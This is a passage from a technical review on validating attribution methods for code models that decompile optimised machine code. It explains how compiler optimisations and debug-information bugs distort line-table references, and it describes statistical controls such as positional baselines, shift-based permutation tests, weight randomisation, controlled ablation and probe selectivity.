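Lines 4 and 6 return the same address, so GCC produces a single instruction for both and makes only the assignment on line 5 conditional. GCC linked that instruction to line 6. In the test program `g_4` is 3, so the program returns at line 4, but the debugger showed line 6. An attribution method that correctly linked the instruction to line 4 would therefore be wrong according to M.

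Conditions can disappear into arithmetic. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* prints the output of Clang 22.1.4 for the statement `if ((a == 0) && (b == 0)) act();` on a 64-bit Arm processor. At O0 there are two conditional branches, one for each comparison. At O3 there is one:

```
    orr  w8, w1, w0        combine a and b bit by bit
    cbz  w8, .LBB0_2       branch if the result is zero
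    ret
.LBB0_2:
    b    act
```

The combined value is zero only if both variables are zero, so one branch is enough. The whole statement is on one line, so a line-level reference is unaffected. A finer reference that mapped the tokens `a == 0` and `b == 0` to separate instructions would fail, because neither comparison has its own branch. The paper also shows that the compiler's own tools can hide this. GCC 15.2 can report how many condition outcomes a test suite might cover. For this statement, it counts four at O0 but two from O1 upwards, without reporting that it has fused the conditions.

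If-conversion removes the branch altogether. The same paper compiles `b = (a == 0) ? 42 : b;` at O3 and gets a conditional select:

```
    mov  w8, #42
    cmp  w0, #0
    csel w0, w8, w1, eq    take 42 if a was zero, else keep b
    ret
```

When a condition and the assignment it controls are on separate lines, an optimising compiler can produce instructions that belong to both. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (Weiss, Schulz and Wittner, 2026) gives an Arm example in which `if (a == 0)` is followed by `b = 42;` on its own line. The compiler turns the assignment into two instructions that take effect only if the comparison succeeded. These instructions also do the work of the missing branch, so they could reasonably be attributed to either line. In another example from the paper, a function that returns 1 if `(A && B) || C` holds and 0 otherwise becomes five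 arithmetic instructions and a return, so the lines `return 1;` and `return 0;` no longer have separate instructions.

Loop unrolling copies the body of a loop so that the processor does fewer jumps. Each copy keeps its line numbers, so M remains correct, but the agreement scores change. Suppose a loop body is one source line with 4 instructions, and the rest of the function has 12. An even spread of attribution gives the line 4/16, or 25 per cent. If the unrolled loop has four copies of the body, the line has 16 of the 28 instructions, and an even spread gives it 57 per cent. The highest possible ratio to an even spread therefore drops from 4 to 1.75. A model might also need only one copy to write the loop body. An attribution that put everything on that copy's four instructions could then be perfectly faithful, yet its AUC would be only 0.625, because the other twelve linked instructions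 would tie at zero with the twelve unlinked ones.

Vectorisation replaces several similar operations with one instruction that handles several numbers at once. If the operations come from the same line in successive iterations of a loop, the instruction still corresponds to one source line. Compilers can also combine similar statements from neighbouring lines, such as four assignments to four elements of an array, so that one instruction corresponds to four source lines.

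Finally, the compiler deletes code that cannot run or whose result is never used. A deleted line has a row of zeros in M, so its share is zero whatever the attribution method does, and its AUC is undefined because there are no linked instructions to compare. Such lines have to be left out. Deletion can also make the record for the remaining code wrong. Di Luna and colleagues report that Clang folded a dead block into a live one and updated the location incorrectly, so the debugger stopped on a line that could not run.

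### Unavoidable loss and compiler bugs

Some of these losses would remain in a compiler without bugs. The merged return instruction in the GCC example comes from both line 4 and line 6. A line table can hold two rows for one address, but compilers normally track one location per instruction, and Di Luna and colleagues treat one line per instruction as a limit of DWARF. The compiler can pick one line, which will be wrong on some runs, or drop both, which makes the record less complete. Di Luna and colleagues suggest that a future version of DWARF could allow several locations for one instruction and let the debugger decide how to use them.

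Other losses are plainly bugs. GCC did not have to put an instruction from `main` in the range for `dm`. But the two kinds of loss are often hard to tell apart. Assaiante and Di Luna (2023) point out in *Where Did My Variable Go?* that an unoptimised build can show whether a reported value is wrong, but not whether a missing one should have been there, since the optimiser may have removed it legitimately.

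In one of Assaiante and Di Luna's GCC examples, a program sets a variable `j` to zero inside a loop and uses it in an array index. GCC works out that the index term is always zero and correctly generates no code for `j`, but it also fails to record in the debug information that `j` was zero. When they moved the assignment before the loop, the machine code stayed the same and the value of `j` appeared in the debug information. A code model that read these two builds without debug information would receive identical input and produce identical attributions, but the agreement of those attributions with a variable reference taken from the debug information could differ between the builds.

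### How often the record is wrong or incomplete

Several research groups have searched systematically for errors in debug information. In an early effort in 2020, Yuanbo Li and colleagues checked the values of variables. As Di Luna and colleagues describe it, Li's method modifies a program so that a debugger can safely stop the optimised build at a chosen line and print a chosen variable. It then compares the value with the one from an unoptimised build at the same point. The method relies on the line information being correct, so it cannot test the accuracy of a line-level reference.

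Di Luna and colleagues built a broader tool called Debug². It generates random C programs, compiles each one with and without optimisation, and steps through both builds in a debugger. The programs take no input and always behave the same way, so the two recorded traces should be consistent. Debug² checks four rules, which the paper calls invariants:

- Every source line that appears in the optimised trace must also appear in the unoptimised one (lines for which the compiler dropped the number are exempt).
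- The chain of function calls leading to a line must not contain a function that never appears there in the unoptimised trace.
- A variable visible at some line in the optimised build must also be visible there in the unoptimised build.
- A function parameter must not take a value in the optimised trace that it never takes in the unoptimised one.

The tool led to reports of 23 bugs in the LLVM tools, 8 in the GNU tools and 3 in the Rust tools. Developers had confirmed 22 of the 34 and fixed 14 by the time of the paper. All 11 LLVM bugs that broke the rule about lines were in the Clang compiler rather than the debugger, as expected, because the compiler writes the line table. About half of the Clang bugs also affected a version from 2017. They occurred most often in stages that move instructions between blocks or rearrange the blocks.

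In tests of 7,500 programs per optimisation level, the rule about lines failed 54 times at O1, 3 times at O2 and 4 times at O3. Di Luna and colleagues think this is probably because the higher levels drop more line numbers, which leaves fewer to be wrong. A count of wrong lines could therefore make O3 look like a better reference than O1 when it is mainly less complete.

These figures are a poor guide to how many links in an ordinary line table are wrong, because the programs are random and three bugs caused nearly all of the violations in one experiment with 1,000 programs. After the developers fixed the reported bugs, violations in the same programs fell from 1,956 to 7. The rule about lines detects only lines that should never have run, so if the compiler gives an instruction the wrong line but that line also runs, Debug² accepts it. This is a serious gap for an attribution study, because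 most of the lines that could be mistaken for one another do run.

Artuso, Di Luna and Querzoni (2022), in *Debugging Debug Information With Neural Networks*, used two neural networks to look for errors in debug information. SLNet learns which sequences of source lines are normal in a debugger trace. It predicts the text of a mostly hidden line from the lines around it, and a bad prediction is a sign that the line is out of place. MapNet takes one source line and the instructions that the debugger assigned to it, and predicts whether they belong together. It was trained on about 349,000 such pairs, half of them with the source lines shuffled. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, MapNet reached an AUC of 0.89 for exchanged source lines and 0.75 for exchanged instructions, but only 0.62 for a missing instruction.

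They then ran both networks on traces from programs compiled by LLVM 13 at Og, a level meant to keep programs easy to debug, and checked the results by hand. At MapNet's best setting, 31 of the 40 functions it ranked as most suspicious contained a mapping error. Debug² caught only 2 of those 31, compared with 11 of the 20 faulty functions that SLNet found.

The comparison group is more useful here than the networks. Artuso and colleagues also checked 40 random samples of the mapping and found errors in 27 per cent of them, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 16 to 43 per cent. This seems to be the closest thing available to an error rate for line information, and it is high for an optimisation level intended for debugging. However, the programs were random ones rather than real software, and a sample counted as faulty if any part of it was wrong, so the share of wrong instructions must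 be lower. The figure also depends on the researchers' own judgement. The LLVM developers had confirmed 2 of the 12 bugs the researchers reported, and the other 10 were still awaiting analysis.

Assaiante and Di Luna studied missing variables instead of wrong lines. They had no reliable reference for which variables should be present, so they used three conjectures about what a good compiler should preserve. If a program passes a variable to a function whose code isn't available to the optimiser, the debugger should be able to show the variable at that call. If a variable contributes to a value that the program stores globally, the debugger should usually be able to show the variable at that assignment. Once a variable has a value, its visibility can get worse as the function proceeds, but should not improve until the program assigns to it again.

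In 1,000 random programs, Clang broke the three conjectures at 84, 885 and 121 distinct places, and GCC at 282, 227 and 134. Over half of Clang's 885 cases came from a single stage that rewrites loop counters. Developers confirmed 24 bugs, 21 in the compilers and 3 in the debuggers. A study that links an instruction's operand to a named variable depends on debug information. Loop counters are a likely weak point, and a decompiler needs them for almost every loop it writes.

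The same paper measured the proportion of source lines a debugger could still stop on, compared with O0, across 5,000 programs. Og generally kept the most lines. GCC lost more lines at O3 than at O2, whereas Clang's results at these two levels were nearly identical. The results also changed between releases of the same compiler. A study should therefore describe its reference by compiler and version as well as optimisation level.

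### Key instructions

When the scheduler mixes the instructions of two lines, as in the price and count example, a debugger that stops at each change of line jumps back and forth between them. LLVM used to recommend breakpoints almost entirely by checking whether the line number had changed since the previous instruction. A person who steps through a program mostly cares about assignments, calls and changes of control flow, and each of these usually has one instruction that completes it. In 2000, Tice and Graham called this the key instruction and proposed that debuggers stop only at key instructions, so that they can ignore the rest of the reordering.

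Sony's *[RFC] Improving is_stmt placement for better interactive debugging* proposed to build this into LLVM, and LLVM's documentation describes the finished version. Each instruction's location gets two extra numbers, one identifying the source construct, or atom, that the instruction belongs to and the other giving its rank within that atom. For `total = price + tax;`, the store has rank 1 and the addition has rank 2, so the addition serves as a backup if the optimiser removes the store. The two loads have no rank. At the end, the compiler finds the best-ranked surviving instructions of each atom, takes the last one in each block, and sets the is_stmt flag there. It then moves the flag up to the start of any unbroken run of instructions with the same line number. When the compiler unrolls a loop, it gives each copy a new atom number so each has its own stopping place.

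LLVM's *[clang] [KeyInstr] Add release note & update option (PR #148244)* (2025) introduced the option, which was off by default. According to LLVM's *Clang 22.1.0 Release Notes*, it is now on by default for optimised plain C and C++ builds that use DWARF. The flag changes listed in LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 do not reverse this. LLVM's debugger, LLDB, ignored the is_stmt flag when the developers wrote the documentation.

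Researchers who read every row of the table get the same links with the feature on or off, but those who read only the flagged rows would get a different reference after upgrading from Clang 21 to Clang 22, even though the machine code and the model had stayed the same.

Even with every row included, a table designed for stepping does not fully record where instructions came from, because each instruction can belong to only one atom. In `a = b = c;`, one load of `c` feeds both assignments, but LLVM can list it as a backup for only one of them. When the optimiser merges two instructions from different atoms, LLVM likewise keeps only one of the atoms.

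Debuggers and references for attribution also serve different purposes. Di Luna and colleagues describe a loop that Clang rearranged so that the processor executed an instruction from line 2 early, before it was clear whether the result would be needed. In the source program, line 2 never ran. The debugger could show line 2, since the processor did execute its instruction, or hide it, since the step would confuse anyone following the source. The developers decided to hide it. That is probably best for a person using a debugger, but a reference for attribution must record that the instruction came from line 2, whether or not the source program would have reached that line.

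### How errors in the record change a score

In a constructed example of how much one lost line number can matter, a function has ten instructions, three of which come from line 3. An attribution method explains the model's output for line 3 and gives these three instructions 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and each of the other seven 0.05. The true share for line 3 is therefore 0.65.

Now suppose the compiler hoists the instruction with 0.30 out of a loop and drops its line number. The measured share is then the sum for the two remaining instructions, 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Excluding the hoisted instruction from the total gives 0.35/0.70 = 0.50, which is better but still too low. If the compiler had assigned the instruction to line 1 instead of dropping the number, the measured share would again be 0.35, and the table would not show that anything was missing.

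For the AUC, there is a simple formula for the effect of random errors. Call an instruction marked if the table links it to the line in question. Let a be the fraction of marked instructions that are in fact irrelevant to the line, and b the fraction of unmarked ones that are in fact relevant. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - a - b)$$

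The formula above follows from the definition of the AUC as the probability that a random marked instruction scores higher than a random unmarked one. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), the table is right about both instructions, and the marked one scores higher with probability equal to the true AUC. With probability ab, the table is wrong about both, and the marked one scores higher with probability one minus the true AUC. Otherwise, both instructions are relevant or both are irrelevant, so each is equally likely to score higher.

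With a true AUC of 0.80, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the three cases contribute 0.72 × 0.80, 0.02 × 0.20 and 0.26 × 0.50, for a total of 0.71. A fairly good attribution method would look mediocre only because of errors in the table. Anyone who knows a and b can reverse the calculation and recover 0.80.

The derivation assumes that the relevant instructions the table missed have the same distribution of attribution scores as the other relevant ones, and likewise for the irrelevant instructions. This assumption fails in the ten-instruction example, where the true AUC is 1 because all three relevant instructions outrank the other seven. After the hoisting, a = 0 and b = 1/8, so the formula predicts a measured AUC of 0.94. But the measured AUC is 14/16, or 0.88, because the lost instruction had the highest score. If the compiler had lost the instruction with a score of 0.15 instead, the measured AUC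 would have been 1. The formula gives the average over the three possible losses, so it is of little help if compilers tend to lose one sort of instruction.

Line-table errors probably fall more often on the instructions a decompiler relies on. The compiler is most likely to disturb the mapping for instructions it can hoist out of loops, share between lines or turn into conditional operations. These include address calculations, loads and comparisons, which a decompiler may well rely on heavily. If so, a correction that assumes the errors are spread evenly would be too small. The errors can also raise agreement between an attribution and the table. A model trained on line tables, such as the one that *Locate, Then Reason* describes, may have learned the table's regular mistakes, and a faithful attribution for that model could then match the table even where the table is wrong.

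### When the model gets worse as well

If agreement falls steadily from O0 to O3, the attribution method may work less well on optimised code, or the table may be less accurate. But the model usually performs worse on optimised code too, because that code resembles its source less closely and is harder to decompile. When the model gets a function wrong, it may have relied on the wrong instructions, and a faithful attribution will then disagree with the table even if the table is accurate.

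The combined effect can be large. In an invented example, attributions have an average AUC of 0.85 on functions that the model decompiles correctly and 0.65 on the others, at every optimisation level. If the model gets 70 per cent of functions right at O0 and 40 per cent at O2, the average AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.73. If the table also has a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 at O2 and no errors at O0, the observed value at O2 is 0.70. Agreement has then dropped by 0.09, even though the attribution method is as good as before.

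Comparing only functions that the model decompiles correctly at both levels removes much of the difference in skill. A tool like Faultless could select them. However, the selected functions would tend to be short and simple, so the result might not carry over to the functions that people most want explained. The errors in the table would also remain. Running an intervention alongside the comparison would help, because it does not use the table. If changing the highly scored instructions alters the model's output as often at O2 as at O0, it is hard to argue that the attributions have become less faithful, even if they agree less with the table.

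### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to report results separately for each optimisation level, because an average over O0 to O3 can hide good agreement at O0 and almost none at O3. Separate reporting requires more test programs to get the same precision for each level, and it does not explain why the levels differ.

Excluding ambiguous instructions, such as those with line 0, is also easy. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* recommends strict bookkeeping for test coverage that would also suit attribution studies. It classifies each region of machine code as attributable, ambiguous, compiler-generated or unmapped, and separately records whether each source item survived intact or was split, merged, copied or eliminated. Items that cannot be attributed count as unresolved and stay in the published total. Excluding instructions has two drawbacks. The remaining instructions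 are those that optimisation changed least, and they still include any with a definite but wrong line.

Accepting a set of lines would be more accurate for merged instructions. In the GCC example, either line 4 or line 6 would count as correct for the shared return. Ordinary debug information rarely contains such sets, so the researcher would need a modified compiler that records every line when it merges two instructions. Larger sets also make chance agreement more likely, so the researcher would have to recompute every baseline with the same sets.

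Another option is to prevent the transformations. GCC has flags that turn off some forms of if-conversion, although other stages can still produce code without branches. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* describes small source markers that keep each condition separate at O3. Its authors work for the company that has applied for a patent on this method. In their example, the markers lengthened a function from 10 bytes to 22. This substantially changes a code model's input, and the study would no longer be about the optimised code that a reverse engineer encounters.

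Comparing compilers can show whether a result is specific to one compiler. If agreement falls sharply at O2 with GCC but not with Clang, GCC's table may be the cause, but the two compilers also produce different machine code, and the model may handle one of them better. A cleaner comparison would use two versions of the same compiler that produce identical machine code for a function but different debug information, for instance from before and after a bug fix. The model's input and its attributions would be the same, so any change in agreement would have to come from the table. There might be few suitable functions.

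The most informative remedy is probably to check a sample by hand. An expert takes, say, 100 source lines at each optimisation level, works out which instructions belong to them, and compares the result with the table. This gives estimates of a and b, and a ceiling for the AUC. If the expert's links are scored as an attribution, with 1 for each relevant instruction and 0 for the rest, their AUC against the table is 1 − (a + b)/2. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.85, and an observed AUC of 0.71 looks better compared with 0.85 than with 1. A real attribution can exceed this ceiling if its ranking happens to follow the table's errors.

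Artuso and colleagues needed 10 to 20 minutes to decide whether one suspicious trace contained a bug. If each line took as long, 100 lines would take 17 to 33 hours per optimisation level. Two experts would be better than one, since they may disagree about merged instructions, and the sample should include real programs as well as random ones. They should work without seeing the attribution scores, because knowing that the model seemed to use an instruction could bias them towards deciding that it belongs to a line.

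## Tests that a measured agreement must pass

Even if the line table has no errors, an attribution can agree with it for reasons unrelated to what the model relied on. The attribution might follow position in the function, or highlight the same kinds of instruction whatever the network has learned. A probe can also be accurate because the probe itself learned the task. Researchers can test for each of these explanations, usually by repeating the analysis with a simple baseline, a scrambled map or a network with random weights.

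### Position alone

A positional baseline links source and machine code by relative position alone. For line ℓ of a function with n lines, it divides the instructions into n equal stretches and picks the ℓth. For line 3 of the earlier twelve-instruction example, it picks instructions 7–9. Its share is 1.0, compared with 0.55 for the attribution.

The comparison also depends on the agreement score. The attribution has an AUC of 0.91, and the baseline has 0.88 because it gives instruction 10 the same score of zero as the unrelated instructions. But a baseline that ranks instructions by their distance from instruction 8, the middle of the stretch, has an AUC of 0.98. It seems fairest to use as the baseline whichever simple positional rule does best on the chosen score.

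Researchers who compared attention with English grammar had the same problem. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) describes an attention head that mostly attends to the previous word. In the texts studied, the previous word had a 42 per cent chance of being grammatically linked to the current one, so the head would agree with a grammar reference fairly often without any sensitivity to grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) compares the heads of BERT, an early transformer, with fixed offsets such as "the word two places to the left". The best single head found the right grammatical partner for 34.5 per cent of words, compared with 26.3 per cent for a baseline that linked neighbouring words. Some heads did far better than the baseline on particular relations. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) reports the same for relations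 such as a verb's subject and object.

Before interpreting the agreement between a code model's attention heads and syntax trees, *What Do They Capture?* (2022) separates heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the next token, from heads whose attention varies with content.

A skill score expresses agreement relative to the baseline. If A is the agreement score of the attribution and A_pos that of the positional baseline, then

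$$\text{skill} = \frac{A - A_{\text{pos}}}{1 - A_{\text{pos}}}$$

A skill score of 0 means the agreement is no better than position alone gives, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses an equivalent formula for probes, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error on a control task. Replacing these errors with 1 − A and 1 − A_pos, respectively, gives the skill score.

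Skill can rise while raw agreement falls. If the attribution's average share falls from 0.70 at O0 to 0.60 at O2, while the baseline's falls from 0.80 to 0.50, skill rises from −0.5 to 0.2. The scheduled code in the previous section, where the instructions of two lines alternate, is an extreme case. Position alone gives line 22 a share of 2/3.5, or 0.57, the same as an even spread.

The skill score is unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect and undefined when the baseline is perfect, as it is for line 3. Averaging A and A_pos over many functions before dividing is safer. Errors in the line table can also make a skill of 1 impossible to reach.

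An attribution that does no better than a position baseline may still be faithful, since the model itself might rely on position, but the agreement isn't evidence that the model connects the right instructions with the right line. Even an attribution that beats this baseline could reflect another shallow rule, such as highlighting every `call` instruction when the source line contains a function call. A second baseline that matches types of instruction to types of source line would test for that.

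### Agreement by chance

A permutation test checks whether an attribution agrees with the real map more than with scrambled ones. The researcher scrambles the map B times, computes the agreement score T_b each time, and compares these with the score for the real map, T_obs:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the real map as one of the possible arrangements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in interpretability, notes that this keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of scrambled maps, B. A small B only limits how small p can be. With 20 scrambled maps, the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048.

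The p-value depends heavily on the scrambling method. For line 3, full shuffling compares the real map with all 495 possible sets of 4 instructions from 12. Only 7 of these sets, including the real one, have a share of at least 0.55, so p = 7/495 = 0.014, which looks convincing.

But at low optimisation, the instructions of a source line usually sit next to each other, and neighbouring instructions tend to have similar attribution scores. In the example, the high scores form a single hump from instructions 6 to 9. A run of four instructions will often overlap with such a hump by luck, whereas four scattered instructions rarely will. Full shuffling therefore compares the real map with arrangements a compiler would rarely produce, and makes chance agreement look less likely than it is.

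Statisticians know this problem from data recorded over time. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) warns that when neighbouring values depend on each other, a permutation test's false-positive rate can be "shockingly different" from the intended one, even in very large samples. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies ordinary shuffling to 300 pairs of unrelated random walks at each sample size to measure how badly the test goes wrong.

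Circular shifting is a better way to scramble. It moves the whole map along by some number of instructions, and anything that runs past the end reappears at the start. This is still a permutation test, but one restricted to shifts, as *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) explains, so it preserves the runs that full shuffling destroys. The shares for the twelve positions of line 3's map are:

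| Run starts at | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The real map starts at instruction 7. One shifted map does better and another ties with it, so counting the real map, p = 3/12 = 0.25. Unlike full shuffling, this test gives little evidence that the agreement is better than chance.

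Shifting also has faults. The two maps that matched or beat the real one start only one or two instructions earlier, so they still overlap with it. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes the same problem in brain recordings, where short recordings do not contain enough independent shifts. Here, only five shifts do not overlap with the real run. None of them reaches 0.55, so p is 1/6, or 0.17, the lowest value that five shifts allow. Even with all the shifts, p cannot go below 1/L for a function with L instructions, which is 0.083 for twelve instructions.

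*fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026) adds that the test is valid only if, when there is no real relationship, shifting leaves the statistical behaviour of the data unchanged. Functions do not quite meet this condition, since they begin with set-up code and end with a return. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) uses a more cautious rule, which shifts one series by up to N steps in each direction and rejects chance at level α only if the unshifted score is among the top α(N + 1). At the usual 0.05 level, N has to be at least 19, so short functions could not pass.

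Pooling functions solves the resolution problem. The researcher shifts each of, say, 200 maps by its own random amount, averages the agreement score over all the functions, and repeats this 999 times. The minimum p is then 0.001, however short the functions are.

Shifting the map cannot rule out position as the explanation for agreement, because it also destroys the map's positional pattern. An attribution that only tracked position would pass the shift test easily. The researcher can preserve the pattern by exchanging maps between functions with the same number of lines and instructions. If the attribution agrees as well with another function's map as with its own, position probably explains the agreement.

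### Randomised weights

An attribution method may produce much the same scores whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the attribution after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared the attributions with those of normally trained networks.

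Plain gradients changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its pictures had looked convincing because they traced the edges in the image, and an edge detector, which involves no training, produced similar pictures.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the object remained visible after randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But randomisation scrambled the signs, so the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the input can dominate the product.

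For code, the result matters when choosing between signed and absolute scores. Taking absolute values before computing a share may keep the part of the attribution that depends least on training. Tokens with large embeddings could then score high in any network. If such tokens are common in the linked instructions, agreement would be high regardless of what the network had learned.

The test is easy to add to a study of a decompiler. The researcher computes the agreement score for the trained model and for, say, 100 copies with random weights, then applies the p-value formula above. Agreement that remains when the weights are random comes from the input, the architecture or the attribution method.

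Passing the test is weak evidence, because an attribution can change with the weights and still be wrong. The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects and trained separate networks to classify one object or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the object that determined the label. The researchers concluded that such checks gave no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation.

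A decompiler allows a similar comparison without retraining, because it produces several lines from one function. If the attributions for lines 2 and 3 highlight the same instructions, the method is probably responding to the input and not to the output it is supposed to explain.

### Ablation with controls

Ablation, unlike the tests so far, checks whether the highlighted parts affect the model's output. But deleting almost anything from an input can hurt the model's performance somewhat, so the size of the drop means little without controls.

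Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, provide a good design. They looked for attention heads that help a language model answer a question from one relevant sentence in a long text, when the answer shares no words with that sentence. Their method, LOCOS, scores a head by what it contributes to the answer as well as where it attends. For each position j in the text, it computes

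$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, u^{\top} W_O v_j$$

where α_j is the attention weight, v_j is the information that the head takes from that position, W_O converts this information into the head's output, and u is the direction that raises the score of the correct answer. LOCOS adds up φ over the relevant sentence and subtracts the contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length.

Gema and colleagues then disabled the highest-ranked heads and tested the model on 800 separate questions. To disable a head, they replaced the vector that determines its attention weights with a typical value for that head rather than zeros, so that later layers would still receive inputs similar to their usual ones. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, disabling 50 heads lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000. When they disabled randomly chosen heads instead,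 the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402.

The random control rules out general damage, but the result could still be circular. LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's score, so disabling them would lower that score even if they had nothing to do with retrieving the answer from the text. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the lowest-ranked heads, which raise the answer's score strongly but mostly from irrelevant parts of the text. Performance stayed close to its level under the random control.

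For Qwen3-8B, ranking heads by attention alone, with everything else the same, gave 0.148, compared with 0.000 when the ranking included the extra term. Lower is better here, so the extra term helped. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, ranking by attention alone worked better, giving 0.118 against 0.369 after disabling 20 heads. Disabling the LOCOS heads also left simple arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts nearly intact, so these heads are not important for every task.

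The same design works for instructions. To test the line 3 attribution, the researcher would remove the four highest-scoring instructions, four random ones or the four lowest-scoring ones, and measure how far the probability of the model's line 3 falls each time. The random instructions should be of similar types and lengths, because removing a jump may do more harm than removing a register copy. Measuring the effect on lines 1, 2 and 4 would show whether the damage is specific to line 3. If the highlighted instructions pass this test and agree with the line table, the agreement is much better evidence that the model uses the right instructions.

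Ablating a group of heads can show that the group matters without showing that each head does. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by a separate causal test, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They interpret the LOCOS heads as a set that matters collectively.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies its input X to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Deleting either node alone leaves the output unchanged. Someone who looks for the smallest part that reproduces the output will find that either node is enough, with no way to choose between them. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which an explanation based only on B does not predict. Forcing B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation based only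 on A.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The earlier objection to deletion tests applies here too, because removing instructions may produce input unlike anything in the training data. Without its `add`, the price and tax example loads two numbers and stores one of them, a sequence an ordinary compiler would rarely produce from a source line. Replacing the instruction with zeros or random tokens does not make the input more natural.

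Random controls help because they also produce unnatural code, but it may not be equally unnatural. Deleting an instruction that sets a register leaves every later use of that register without a source, and a faithful attribution may well select such instructions more often than a random control does.

One test is to change the source and recompile. At O0, replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign should turn `add` into `imul` and leave the other instructions unchanged. The altered function is an ordinary program with a known correct translation, so the researcher can check that the model now writes a multiplication. But this tests only differences that an edit to the source can produce. At O3, a small edit might also change instructions throughout the function.

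Madsen and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore text in which a special mask token has replaced anything from none to all of the tokens. A missing token is therefore a normal input. To find the contribution of token i, they replace it with the mask and record how far the output score falls. Their requirement that an attribution predict the effects of interventions then becomes:

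$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

Here Δ is the observed change in the output score, Δ̂ is the change the attribution implies, and ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. If an attribution implies that masking the `add` will lower the score of the plus sign by 2.0, and the score falls by 1.7, the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.5 but fails with a tolerance of 0.2.

Another advantage of masking for code is that all the other instructions keep their positions. However, fine-tuning an existing decompiler on partly masked functions would produce a different model. Training with gaps encourages a network to infer missing instructions from their neighbours, so the fine-tuned model might depend less on any single instruction than the original did. Masking random tokens also may not produce the pattern a test needs, such as every instruction of one source line masked and all the others intact.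 The proposal is more convincing as a test of models trained on masked functions from the start than as a test of existing ones.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes need different tests, because a probe is itself a trained model. A sufficiently flexible probe can learn almost any labelling from states that merely identify the token. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a second task that has meaningless labels. For the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can get this control task right only by memorising which label belongs to which word. They then define

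$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

With ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

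Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to read.

For a probe that predicts whether an instruction sits inside a loop, the control task would randomly label each distinct instruction yes or no. If 80 per cent of the test instructions also occur in the training data, memorising every training label gives a maximum expected control accuracy of 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on the real task would then have a selectivity of at least 5 points even if it memorised everything it could. Code has many names, addresses and constants that occur only once, so the maximum is likely to be lower than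 in English. Assigning the random labels to general forms, such as "load from memory into a register", would raise it.

Position can confound probes as well as attributions, since loops tend to sit in the middle of a function. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a state taken from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model answer directly, and earlier states help more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how much a probe gains from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The same shuffle would also work as a control for a loop probe.

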